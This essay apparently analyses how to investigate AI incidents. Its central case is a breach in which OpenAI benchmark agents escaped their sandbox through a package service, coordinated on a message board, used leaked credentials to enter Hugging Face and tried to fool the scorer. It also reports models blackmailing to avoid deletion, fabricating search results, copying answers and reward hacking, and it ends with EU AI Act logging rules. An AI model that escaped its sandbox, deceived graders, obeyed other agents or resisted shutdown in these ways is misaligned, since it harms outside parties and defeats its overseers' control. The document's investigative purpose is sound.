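A rare behaviour also gives investigators few cases to compare. If the model uses a workaround in 13% of runs, 100 runs will produce about 13 workarounds. Suppose the model chose the narrow review after 70% of workarounds and in 50% of other runs. A standard comparison would miss that difference about 70% of the time.

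Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so the researchers rely on convergent findings, in which several independent experiments support the same explanation. The first two results for Kimi converge in this way. But ten experiments may agree and all be wrong if the model recognises each one as a test, just as two leaked credentials from the same web page count as one piece of evidence.

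Investigators can check the method on cases where they know the answer. In one experiment, an agent has to repay a friend, and a second address differs from the friend's by one letter. The researchers secretly instruct one agent to send the money to the wrong address. For another agent, they edit the records of an ordinary payment so that the agent appears to have used the wrong address innocently. A good investigation should incriminate the first agent and clear the second.

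### When the stated reason is not the operative one

A chain of thought can contain a reason that had no influence on the action. The post cites two studies of tests in which models blackmail people who plan to delete them. The models' reasoning sometimes mentions self-preservation, but Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had a negligible effect on how often the blackmail occurred. To test a sentence's effect, an investigator removes it and lets the model continue from that point many times. If the model blackmails people as often as before, the sentence made little difference.

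Hopman and colleagues found a larger influence in the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed this instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The formula for the probability of necessity gives:

(0.86 − 0.18) / 0.86 = 0.79

If the instruction never prevents blackmail, about 79% of the blackmail in the original test would not have happened without the instruction. The remaining 18% needs another explanation.

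The system may also have acted for a reason that an investigator would not consider if a person had done the same thing. When testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in web search results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented other results. A person who did this might be protecting their employer, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, which is an attacker's attempt to control a model through text that it reads. The model had been trained to ignore such text.

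An experiment's result can be ambiguous too. In another test, Kimi had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve maths problems, and it often just copied in the answers to the practice set. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that Kimi had shown poor judgement and had not meant to cheat. But the question could also have made Kimi think somebody was watching. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator could tell Kimi that a person will review its work, but not mention copied answers. If the copying continued, poor judgement would be the more likely explanation.

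Developers can make the chain of thought less useful as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. A less readable chain of thought would mainly harm the first step of an investigation. Even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not replace a readable chain of thought, because the investigator would still have to know which questions to ask. Few people would have thought to ask, for example, whether Claude had mistaken a search result for an attack.

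### Three kinds of factor

Investigators may know what an agent was trying to do but not what led it to try. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, and contextual factors come from the task and the agent's surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. These errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but system and contextual factors produce them.

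According to the paper, an investigator needs activity logs, information about tools, and system documentation and access. The table matches this evidence to the three groups.

| Kind of factor | Examples | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, feedback, training method, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), harness | Training records, earlier versions, and access to run the system with one part changed |
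| Contextual | Unclear request, small budget, unavailable tool, hostile text on a web page | The complete inputs, and each tool's permissions, version and errors |
| Cognitive | Overlooked warning, misunderstood request, poor decision | The transcript, including the chain of thought and the tool results |

In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which is a system factor. An investigator with access could ask Grok the same questions with the old and new prompts. A contextual factor may be present only when the tools are in a certain state. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service agent gives generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from reading the customer's order history. To test this, the investigator would check whether the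 generic advice coincides with failed requests in the tool's log.

When a programming agent overlooks the cause of a bug, an investigator who reads only the transcript may blame the agent's reasoning, even if the harness left out error messages the agent needed. The transcript contains only what the harness passed on, so the investigator has to compare it with the program's full output.

The groups can also overlap. A badly designed reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever group helps to find a repair. When hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak private data, the developer can filter the agent's inputs, and the operator can block the page.

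### What the Hugging Face agents were looking for

Each agent in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests had to break into a target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. Its instructions allowed it to use only one particular vulnerability. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the early explanation for the Hugging Face intrusion, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tests. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the program that scored them worked.

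Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool this check, and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI had not included the check in its tests. As far as the investigators could tell, an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

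The investigators had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined the attack when the number of new participants peaked. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
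| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 had both of the first two reasons (97 + 89 − 100 = 86), so the counts alone are not enough to choose between the two accounts. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They found the two motives hard to separate, because a record of another agent's run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

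OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is closer to the early account. It describes agents that expected Hugging Face to hold solutions and broke in to solve their tasks. The investigators had not seen that report before publication.

The agents' behaviour gives the scorer account some support apart from their stated reasons. Many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and so that there was none to steal. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the message board was aimed at making a flag look legitimate or interfering with the grading. One of the main coordinators later told agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the test programs. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

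This evidence makes METR and Redwood's account the more plausible one, but all of it comes from observation. The investigators completed the first step of model forensics but could not carry out the second on the main model.

The agents' error about the scorer does not make the attack a mistake in the post's sense. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that their behaviour or that of other agents was unintended. The investigators found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised machine, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

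The agents may also have been confused about who could give them orders. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, so they might have treated an assignment on the board as a legitimate instruction. This could explain why some agents joined the attack, but it is a poor explanation for those that joined despite recognising that it was out of scope.

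### How much the impossible tasks explain

The ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into with the permitted vulnerability. These targets were included unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether someone can exploit a given flaw. Wijk and colleagues describe how an impossible task leads an agent to the board. When the agent cannot succeed legitimately, it looks for other methods and tries to download different versions of the software. In doing so, it notices OpenAI's package service, where it finds the messages from other agents.

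Having an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used it. If there were 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, at least 4,800 of those 6,000 never used the board. Some may have had too little time or computing budget to find it.

To measure how much the impossible tasks mattered, an investigator would compare how often they occur among the agents on the board and among all agents. Suppose 80% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, compared with 35% of all agents. The relative chance of joining would be:

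(0.80 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.65) = 7.4

Agents with impossible tasks would then have been about seven times as likely to join. Wijk and colleagues say the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, but do not give the share. Their analysis covered only agents that used the board, so it could not show what the other agents with impossible tasks did differently.

Removing the impossible tasks would be a sensible fix whatever the exact figure is, but it would not explain why these agents responded to failure by attacking another company when they could have reported that the task was impossible.

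### What the agents may have learned in training

OpenAI's report describes a similar sequence in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by giving it no internet access. The agent kept trying to reach the internet, including through the package service, where it failed but accidentally left a file. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the first message board developed from them.

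According to OpenAI, the internal research agents that started a new board in July had been in training while the earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available. This makes it plausible that training had strengthened the habit. OpenAI also says that reward hacking is a common problem in training. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Persistence, OpenAI adds, is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

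However, even if agents could use the board in training, that does not show that training rewarded its use. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common when the behaviour leads to higher rewards than the alternatives. Suppose agents that used the board solved 30% of their training tasks, while agents that did not use it solved 10% of the same tasks. Training would then have favoured using the board. If both groups solved 10%, training would have done little directly to encourage its use. Only OpenAI could check this, by comparing the rewards in its training records.

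Training might also explain why the agents tried to falsify the actions in their transcripts but not their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may therefore have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. The agents could also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper.

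### The missing experiments

Investigators could test these explanations by running the same model in a closed copy of the test environment, with a simulated service in place of Hugging Face. According to the post, this requires the operator to have kept at least the transcript and a snapshot of the files. If a live service cannot be restored, another language model might imitate its responses.

In this invented example, the investigators run the model 100 times in each setting.

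| Change to the setting (invented) | Runs with an attack on the outside service |
|---|---:|
| None | 60 |
| The prompt explains exactly how the scorer works | 12 |
| The agent receives the correct flag | 52 |
| The task is possible | 20 |
| The prompt says that other agents have no authority | 45 |

These results would favour METR and Redwood's account. Agents that already had the answer would attack nearly as often as before, while agents that understood the scorer would mostly stop. The four reductions add up to 111 runs, more than the 60 runs that had an attack, because one attack can depend on several conditions.

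Investigators would have to count cheating separately from attacks. Once an agent knew that the scorer checked only the flag, it could submit the calculated flag without attacking anyone. The number of attacks would fall, but the agent would still be cheating. The false belief about the scorer may explain why the agents went to Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and blocked research access to it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. It might respond differently to the same changes, so tests on it would be a poor substitute. OpenAI did not report deleting the main model, so somebody could perhaps still run the experiments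 under strict controls.

In July 2026, before its researchers arrived at OpenAI, METR proposed a general framework for such investigations. It had earlier documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

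Under the framework, investigators establish the scope of the behaviour by asking which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They look for the root cause by asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

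| What METR's framework asks for | What the investigators at OpenAI had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
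| Ablation tests | Nothing, for the same reason |

In an ablation test, investigators retrain a model without part of its training data and compare it with the original. If a model trained without access to a message board is much less likely to start one, the original model's access to a board in training was probably part of the cause. Retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators might start with a smaller one, although it might not behave the same way.

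### Scope and redaction

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model. It allowed them to quote at most 30 passages from the agents' original reasoning. The investigators were not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

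A company with this much control could shape the explanation. It may also decide whether the same researchers get access after the next incident, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They knew that a difficult process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

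They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note in their report. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more transcripts when their own checks showed that the first set was incomplete. They consider the arrangement a good precedent.

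This reply is fairly convincing about what the agents did and the reasons they gave. The investigators had checked the transcripts against the message board, and a company that wanted to hide the agents' conduct would have had little reason to hand over another thousand transcripts.

The reply is much weaker on why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI asked the investigators to add a question about whether the benchmark had contributed, and they found that its impossible tasks had. They could not ask the same question about training. The published explanation is therefore bound to give more weight to contextual factors than to system factors, even if every sentence in it is true. The investigators' assurance about the redactions also covers only the material they had seen, which did not include the training records.

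## When a causal explanation is good enough

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to the impossible tasks in the benchmark, the models' persistence over long runs, and the messages that agents sent one another. Engineers can act on that explanation, but it leaves open why the agents attacked another company when they could have reported that they were stuck. A reader may therefore wonder whether it is good enough.

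Philosophers have proposed several standards for explanations, and a short answer shows how they differ. Suppose somebody asks why an agent broke into Hugging Face and is told that "the agent had network access". This is true in a sense, but the agents had to find their own way out through OpenAI's package service.

### Four standards for one short answer

The philosopher Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. He describes a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, so nobody could give the whole history. By Lewis's standard, the short answer explains something because it rules out some possibilities, such as the agents staying sealed in their sandbox while a person broke in.

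Lewis also lists ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory, and the short answer has at least three of these faults. It leaves too many possibilities open. It adds nothing new for anyone who knows that the intruder came over the internet. It may also leave a false belief uncorrected, since a listener could easily assume that OpenAI had given the agents an internet connection.

On James Woodward's account, an explanation should let people work out how the outcome would have differed if somebody had changed the factor it names. The short answer passes the simplest version of this test, because an agent with no route out could not have broken in. But it supports only that one comparison. A factor that comes in degrees would be more informative. For example, OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board, which suggests that fewer might have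 joined if they had had less time.

Peter Lipton held that a why-question usually contains a contrast, even if nobody states it. In one of his examples, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, though most of them never do. Syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, has paresis, but not why Jones rather than Doe, who also had syphilis, has it. Similarly, network access explains why these agents attacked rather than agents with no route out, but not why about 700 agents attacked while most of the tens of thousands in the same experiments did not.

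On mechanistic accounts, such as Carl Craver's, an explanation must show how the parts of a system act together to produce the result. The short answer names one part but leaves out what it did. A mechanistic answer would describe how agents found one another's notes in the package service, reached the internet through it, collected leaked credentials and used them to enter Hugging Face's servers. Craver also warns about filler terms such as "process" or "encode", which can stand in for a step nobody understands, and "misaligned" can be used the same way in an AI audit.

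Lewis is more lenient about such words. A doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" at least denies that somebody is secretly giving the patients a different drug. In the same way, someone who says "the model was misaligned" denies that a person was directing the agents.

### What the asker already knows

In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, whether something is an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. They use an example from the philosopher Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not the effects of asbestos needs to be told how the fibres cause cancer, while a doctor who knows those effects but has never met him needs to be told about his job.

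Let K be the set of situations that the asker considers possible. A factor X explains an event for that person if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The event happens in every situation in K, so the asker already accepts that it happened.
- **EX2.** X is a sufficient cause of the event in every situation in K where X is present. (A sufficient cause may include irrelevant extras.)
- **EX3.** X contains nothing superfluous.
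- **EX4.** X is present in some of the situations in K and absent from others, so the asker learns something from it.

Hugging Face's security staff knew that their intruder had network access, so the short answer fails EX4 for them. A manager at OpenAI who believed the sandbox was sealed would learn something from that answer. Suppose the manager, after hearing of the intrusion, considers three situations possible.

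| Situation (invented) | Probability |
|---|---:|
| An agent had network access and broke in | 0.72 |
| An agent had network access, but a person broke in | 0.08 |
| No agent had network access, and a person broke in | 0.20 |

Network access fails EX2 because of the second situation, where it is present but is not the cause. Halpern and Pearl call such a factor a partial explanation and measure its goodness as the probability that it was a cause, given that it was present:

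goodness = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9

A partial explanation can score well here and still be of little use. Oxygen is part of the cause of almost every fire, but it hardly helps anyone understand why a particular forest burned. Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power captures this by taking the probability of the event given the factor, as judged before anyone knew the event had happened. If agents with a route to the internet break into another company in one test out of 1,000, the explanatory power of that route is only 0.001.

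### Hoop tests and smoking guns

These standards describe what an explanation should contain, but an auditor also needs a way to tell whether it is true. Political scientists who study single events, such as the outbreak of a war, use a method called process tracing. For each possible explanation, they work out what evidence should exist if it were true, then look for that evidence. Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests they use.

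A hoop test checks for evidence that must be there if the explanation is true. An explanation that fails is probably wrong, but one that passes gains little support, because the evidence could easily be there anyway. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would hardly ever exist unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it does little to weaken the explanation. Likelihood ratios, used earlier to measure the strength of a match between two organisations' records, can express both tests.

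Suppose a shared folder has vanished and the auditor suspects an agent.

| Evidence (invented) | Probability if the agent deleted the folder | Probability if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoop test: the agent's account had permission to delete the folder | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking-gun test: the file server's log shows the deletion in the agent's session | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.7 |

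If the account had no permission, the odds that the agent did it fall by a factor of 25. If the server's log shows no deletion, the odds fall by less than a third, because in this example the server keeps its log for only a few days.

A hoop test rules out an explanation when evidence it requires is missing, so the test is only as good as the assumption that the evidence must be there. Suppose an auditor suspects agents of attacking an outside company and assumes they would have needed an internet connection. The settings of OpenAI's sandbox would have cleared the agents by that test, even though they had made their own way out. An auditor has to test what a capable agent could reach, because the settings show only what somebody meant to allow.

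OpenAI provides evidence for a hoop test of its own explanation. If impossible tasks drove agents to the message board, the tasks they discussed there should mostly be ones that nobody can solve. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was far more likely to come up than a solved one:

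(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) = 47

So the explanation passes comfortably. However, the 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark paper's estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because every impossible task should be among the unsolved ones. Models may have obtained some of the correct answers in ways the rules did not permit.

The result also doesn't show how impossible tasks led agents to join the board. An agent that cannot finish its task keeps working, and agents with more time were more likely to join. A very long but solvable task might therefore have had the same effect, in which case removing the impossible tasks would not be enough. A developer could test this by giving agents solvable tasks that take a long time.

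A training record in which going out of bounds earned a reward would be a smoking gun for the claim that training taught the models to do it. OpenAI found such records. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Another took control of its machine to change the time on a social media post, because the tool it was meant to use could not do this. OpenAI says that the model received positive rewards in cases like these.

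These records are strong evidence that training sometimes rewarded going out of bounds. They are weaker evidence that the rewards led to the attack in July, since the models might have behaved the same way without the rewards. OpenAI adds that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply. The training explanation predicts both increases, but Wijk and colleagues could not check either one.

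### When to stop asking why

An investigator can always ask another question, whichever line of questions they follow. One line leads from the intrusion to what the agents wanted, then to their impossible tasks, and then to how the benchmark came to contain such tasks. Other lines lead to the responders who let the tests continue in June and to training.

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, observed that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach something familiar, or reach something they know how to fix. All three reasons could apply to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI locked away the main model, so nobody could question it further. OpenAI's report describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem, which makes the behaviour seem familiar. The company could also repair the package service. These are understandable reasons to stop, but none of them shows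 that the investigator has found the most important cause.

The choice of stopping point affects how people describe the whole event. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises missed warnings and gaps in governance. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Lewis argues that people who name different things as "the cause" of a crash can agree on its whole causal history and differ only about which part matters for their inquiry, which may be the part that is easiest to remedy or the part that deserves the most blame. He would therefore see no factual disagreement between IANS and OpenAI here.

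Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, thinks searching for a single root cause is harmful because it encourages investigators to stop at a broken component or a person's mistake. The organisation then fixes that one problem and leaves the conditions that produced it. She treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system, including designers, managers and regulators as well as equipment. Investigators who use her approach ask which controls should have prevented the accident, why each one failed, and why people's decisions seemed reasonable to them at the time.

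Such an analysis can list forty contributing factors without showing which matter most. Investigators can rank them by estimating how much difference a change to each would make. Outsiders have a bigger problem with access. To answer Leveson's questions, they need to interview managers and see records of their decisions, but the agreement with OpenAI put OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation process outside the scope of the METR and Redwood review.

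OpenAI's planned repairs are closer to Leveson's approach than to a search for one root cause, because they cover security, monitoring, training and incident response. But they apply only within the company. Experts at IANS say the report leaves open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

A practical rule is to keep asking why as long as the next answer could change what somebody does. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They needed clearer warning criteria if they thought the activity was harmless, or the authority to stop the run if they doubted they had it. OpenAI does not report the reason for their advice. It plans to define which behaviours responders must escalate and to clarify who may halt a run. Making both changes may well be sensible, but without the reason, a reader cannot tell which would have mattered in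 June.

### Five criteria

An auditor can combine these ideas into a checklist. The list is a synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it as a whole.

1. **The effect is fully described.** This comes from Lipton's contrasts and from EX1. In *Causes and Explanations*, heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain is a cause of the fire in June, but not of there being a fire. Similarly, an outage that delays an agent's attack from Monday to Tuesday is a cause of the Tuesday attack, but not of there being an attack.
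2. **The chain has no unexplained step.** This is the mechanistic requirement. Lewis points out that there are always further links between any two events, so an auditor cannot list them all. It is enough to fill in every step where a filler term hides the answer or where two possible explanations diverge.
3. **Changing the named factor changes the effect.** This is Woodward's standard. If several causes were each sufficient, the auditor may have to change them together, as the definition of actual cause allows.
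4. **The investigators tested rival explanations.** This comes from process tracing. Evidence that fits one explanation is of little value if it fits the others equally well.
5. **The explanation states what remains unexplained.** This follows from Lewis's view that explanation is something people have more or less of, and from Halpern and Pearl's measure of partial explanations. Leveson's criticism is a reason to include the people and organisations that nobody examined.

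Some of the remainder may be chance. Two copies of a model given the same instructions can behave differently, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Lewis argues that people can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than the alternative, since the causal history would have been the same either way. If 60 of 100 identical runs end in an attack, an auditor may be able to explain why the rate is so high, but not why run 17 ended in an attack and run 18 did not.

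### The criteria applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

The table applies the criteria to OpenAI's explanation, together with the evidence from the METR and Redwood investigation.

| Criterion | Published evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect fully described | OpenAI gives a dated list of events and names the systems affected, but refers to some of what the agents took only as "limited internal data" | Mostly met |
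| No unexplained step | The records connect the impossible tasks, the message board and the break-in, but the origin of the agents' willingness to attack is much less clear | Met for how it happened, partly met for why |
| Changing the factor changes the effect | One preliminary experiment, which changed something other than the three main factors | Mostly unmet |
| Rivals tested | The two reports disagree about what the agents were looking for, and neither includes an experiment that could decide | Partly met |
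| Remainder stated | Wijk and colleagues list what they could not examine, while OpenAI calls its own understanding "evolving" | Partly met |

The description of the effect also has a gap at the end. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped after a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment, a day before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. They do not know why the agents stopped, but the cutoff came too late to be the cause. Anyone who wants to learn from this case how to stop an attack by hundreds of agents would need to find out what the cause was.

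The experiment is the closest thing to an intervention in the published evidence. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on the benchmark. When OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from one of its commercial products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been. If this result holds up, the bare research setup was an important part of the cause.

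The results call for caution, partly because OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. Its report calls the commercial harness ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The experiment also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The report does not name the model tested, and OpenAI had stopped running the main model by 25 July. It also gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Showing a hundredfold drop would take about 1,000 runs without a violation if the original rate was 30%, and about 15,000 if it was 2%.

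The evidence for the three main factors is observational. Persistence has the best support, because OpenAI set how long agents could work and found that participation rose when they could work longer. If it set these limits without regard to the task, this is close to an experiment. To test the effect of messages between agents, OpenAI could rerun the benchmark in isolation, first without the message board and then with a copy of it, and compare how often agents try to leave the sandbox.

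The remainder is larger than either report makes clear. Wijk and colleagues reviewed almost no data from before 7 July, but the first message board dates from May. OpenAI is therefore the only source for how the behaviour began and how training affected it, which are the parts of the explanation that matter most for other models.

### Does adequacy depend on the purpose?

The same evidence may be enough for one purpose and too little for another. On 20 July OpenAI cut its research agents off from the package service, which did not require knowing the agents' goals. Assigning blame requires knowing what the responders understood on 27 June and what their duties were. Predicting how the next model will behave requires knowing what training rewarded.

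The best argument for judging an explanation by the reader's purpose is that no alternative seems possible. If the causal history of an event is practically endless, every explanation leaves out almost all of it, and only the reader's purpose can determine which omissions matter. For this reason, Lewis criticises the older ideal of a complete explanation, a set of laws and conditions that together guarantee the event. Such a set may contain a great deal that readers were content to take for granted and nothing about what they urgently want to know. A fixed standard could also delay repairs until investigators had answered questions that the repairs don't depend on.

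Those who believe in a fixed core can reply that purpose determines which question is asked, but not which answers are true. Lewis himself gives the example of people who hope that every explanation of current events will reveal a CIA plot. A good explanation tells them about a plot if there was one, but telling them about a plot that never existed has no merit, even if it is what they hope to hear. By the same reasoning, an explanation that reassures customers may serve the company's purpose well, but that does not make it adequate.

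A false explanation can also fail to serve its apparent purpose. In July, Fortune reported that the models were looking for answers to the benchmark and may not have considered this cheating. A developer who relied on that explanation might have locked up the answers and told the models what counts as cheating. Neither measure would have addressed the problem, because the later investigation found that the agents seemed to be looking for information about the scorer more than for answers, and that they often knew they were not allowed to do what they were doing.

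Prediction is the hardest case for a fixed core, because people can predict an outcome well from a factor that doesn't cause it, as they predict a storm from a falling barometer. An operator could use unsolved tasks to predict which agents will turn up on a message board, even if the real cause is how long the agents run. But the prediction would fail once the operator replaced the impossible tasks with slow but solvable ones. To predict what happens after a repair like this, the operator needs a factor that affects the outcome.

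Whoever is asking, an explanation has to be true, the effect has to depend on the factor it names, and the investigators have to admit what they have not explained. The purpose can reasonably decide which contrast to explain, how detailed the causal chain should be and which rival explanations are worth testing. An auditor should therefore write down the question before judging the answer. The published explanation shows how the agents got out of OpenAI's network well enough to guide repairs, but it does not fully explain why nobody stopped them in June, because it still lacks the reason for the on-call staff's advice.

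## What the law requires about records, reports and causes

Lawmakers have also had to decide how good a causal explanation must be, and their answers depend on its purpose. A regulator who wants an early warning can act on a suspicion, but a court needs better grounds to order a company to pay compensation. The court may accept less when the company holds all the evidence.

### What a log must contain

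Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In an audit, the deployer is usually the operator.

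*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These are events that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

The law sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. It need not include input that led to no match. If the system often failed to recognise people from one ethnic group, an auditor could not discover this from a log that met only the minimum.

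For other systems, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* explains, the Act does not specify which data to record, so providers have to work it out from their risk assessment. That is reasonable for known risks, but a log designed this way is least likely to cover effects the provider did not foresee. The Act sets no minimum for coverage or fidelity. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

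These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 12 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

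### Which incidents count as serious

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets most of these harms narrowly.

| Harm in the Act | Interpretation in the draft guidance |
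|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes hospital treatment and chronic illness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property must be unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of its purchase price |

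Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it fails to perform as its technical documentation states. This is close to an unaccounted effect, but a provider must report the malfunction only if one of the four harms follows.

The draft gives four examples of indirect causation:

- A system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags somebody as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
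- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

A person or organisation makes the final decision in every example, so a system can still be a cause when a human decides after it. The draft excludes harm that results from users' wrong and unexpected use of the system. The loan example is hard to reconcile with the table, because one refused loan shows indirect causation but would not be a large-scale interference with anybody's rights. The provider would therefore probably not have to report it.

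Under the Commission's version of the but-for test, an incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. As with the password published at exactly 14:00:00, describing the harm this precisely helps with pre-emption but also means that anything that affected the timing counts as a cause. It does not help with simultaneous causes that would each have been sufficient alone.

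The words "probably would not have" allow a provider to use statistics. The system would count as a cause if the probability of necessity were 0.75, but not if it were 0.4.

### Reporting before the cause is certain

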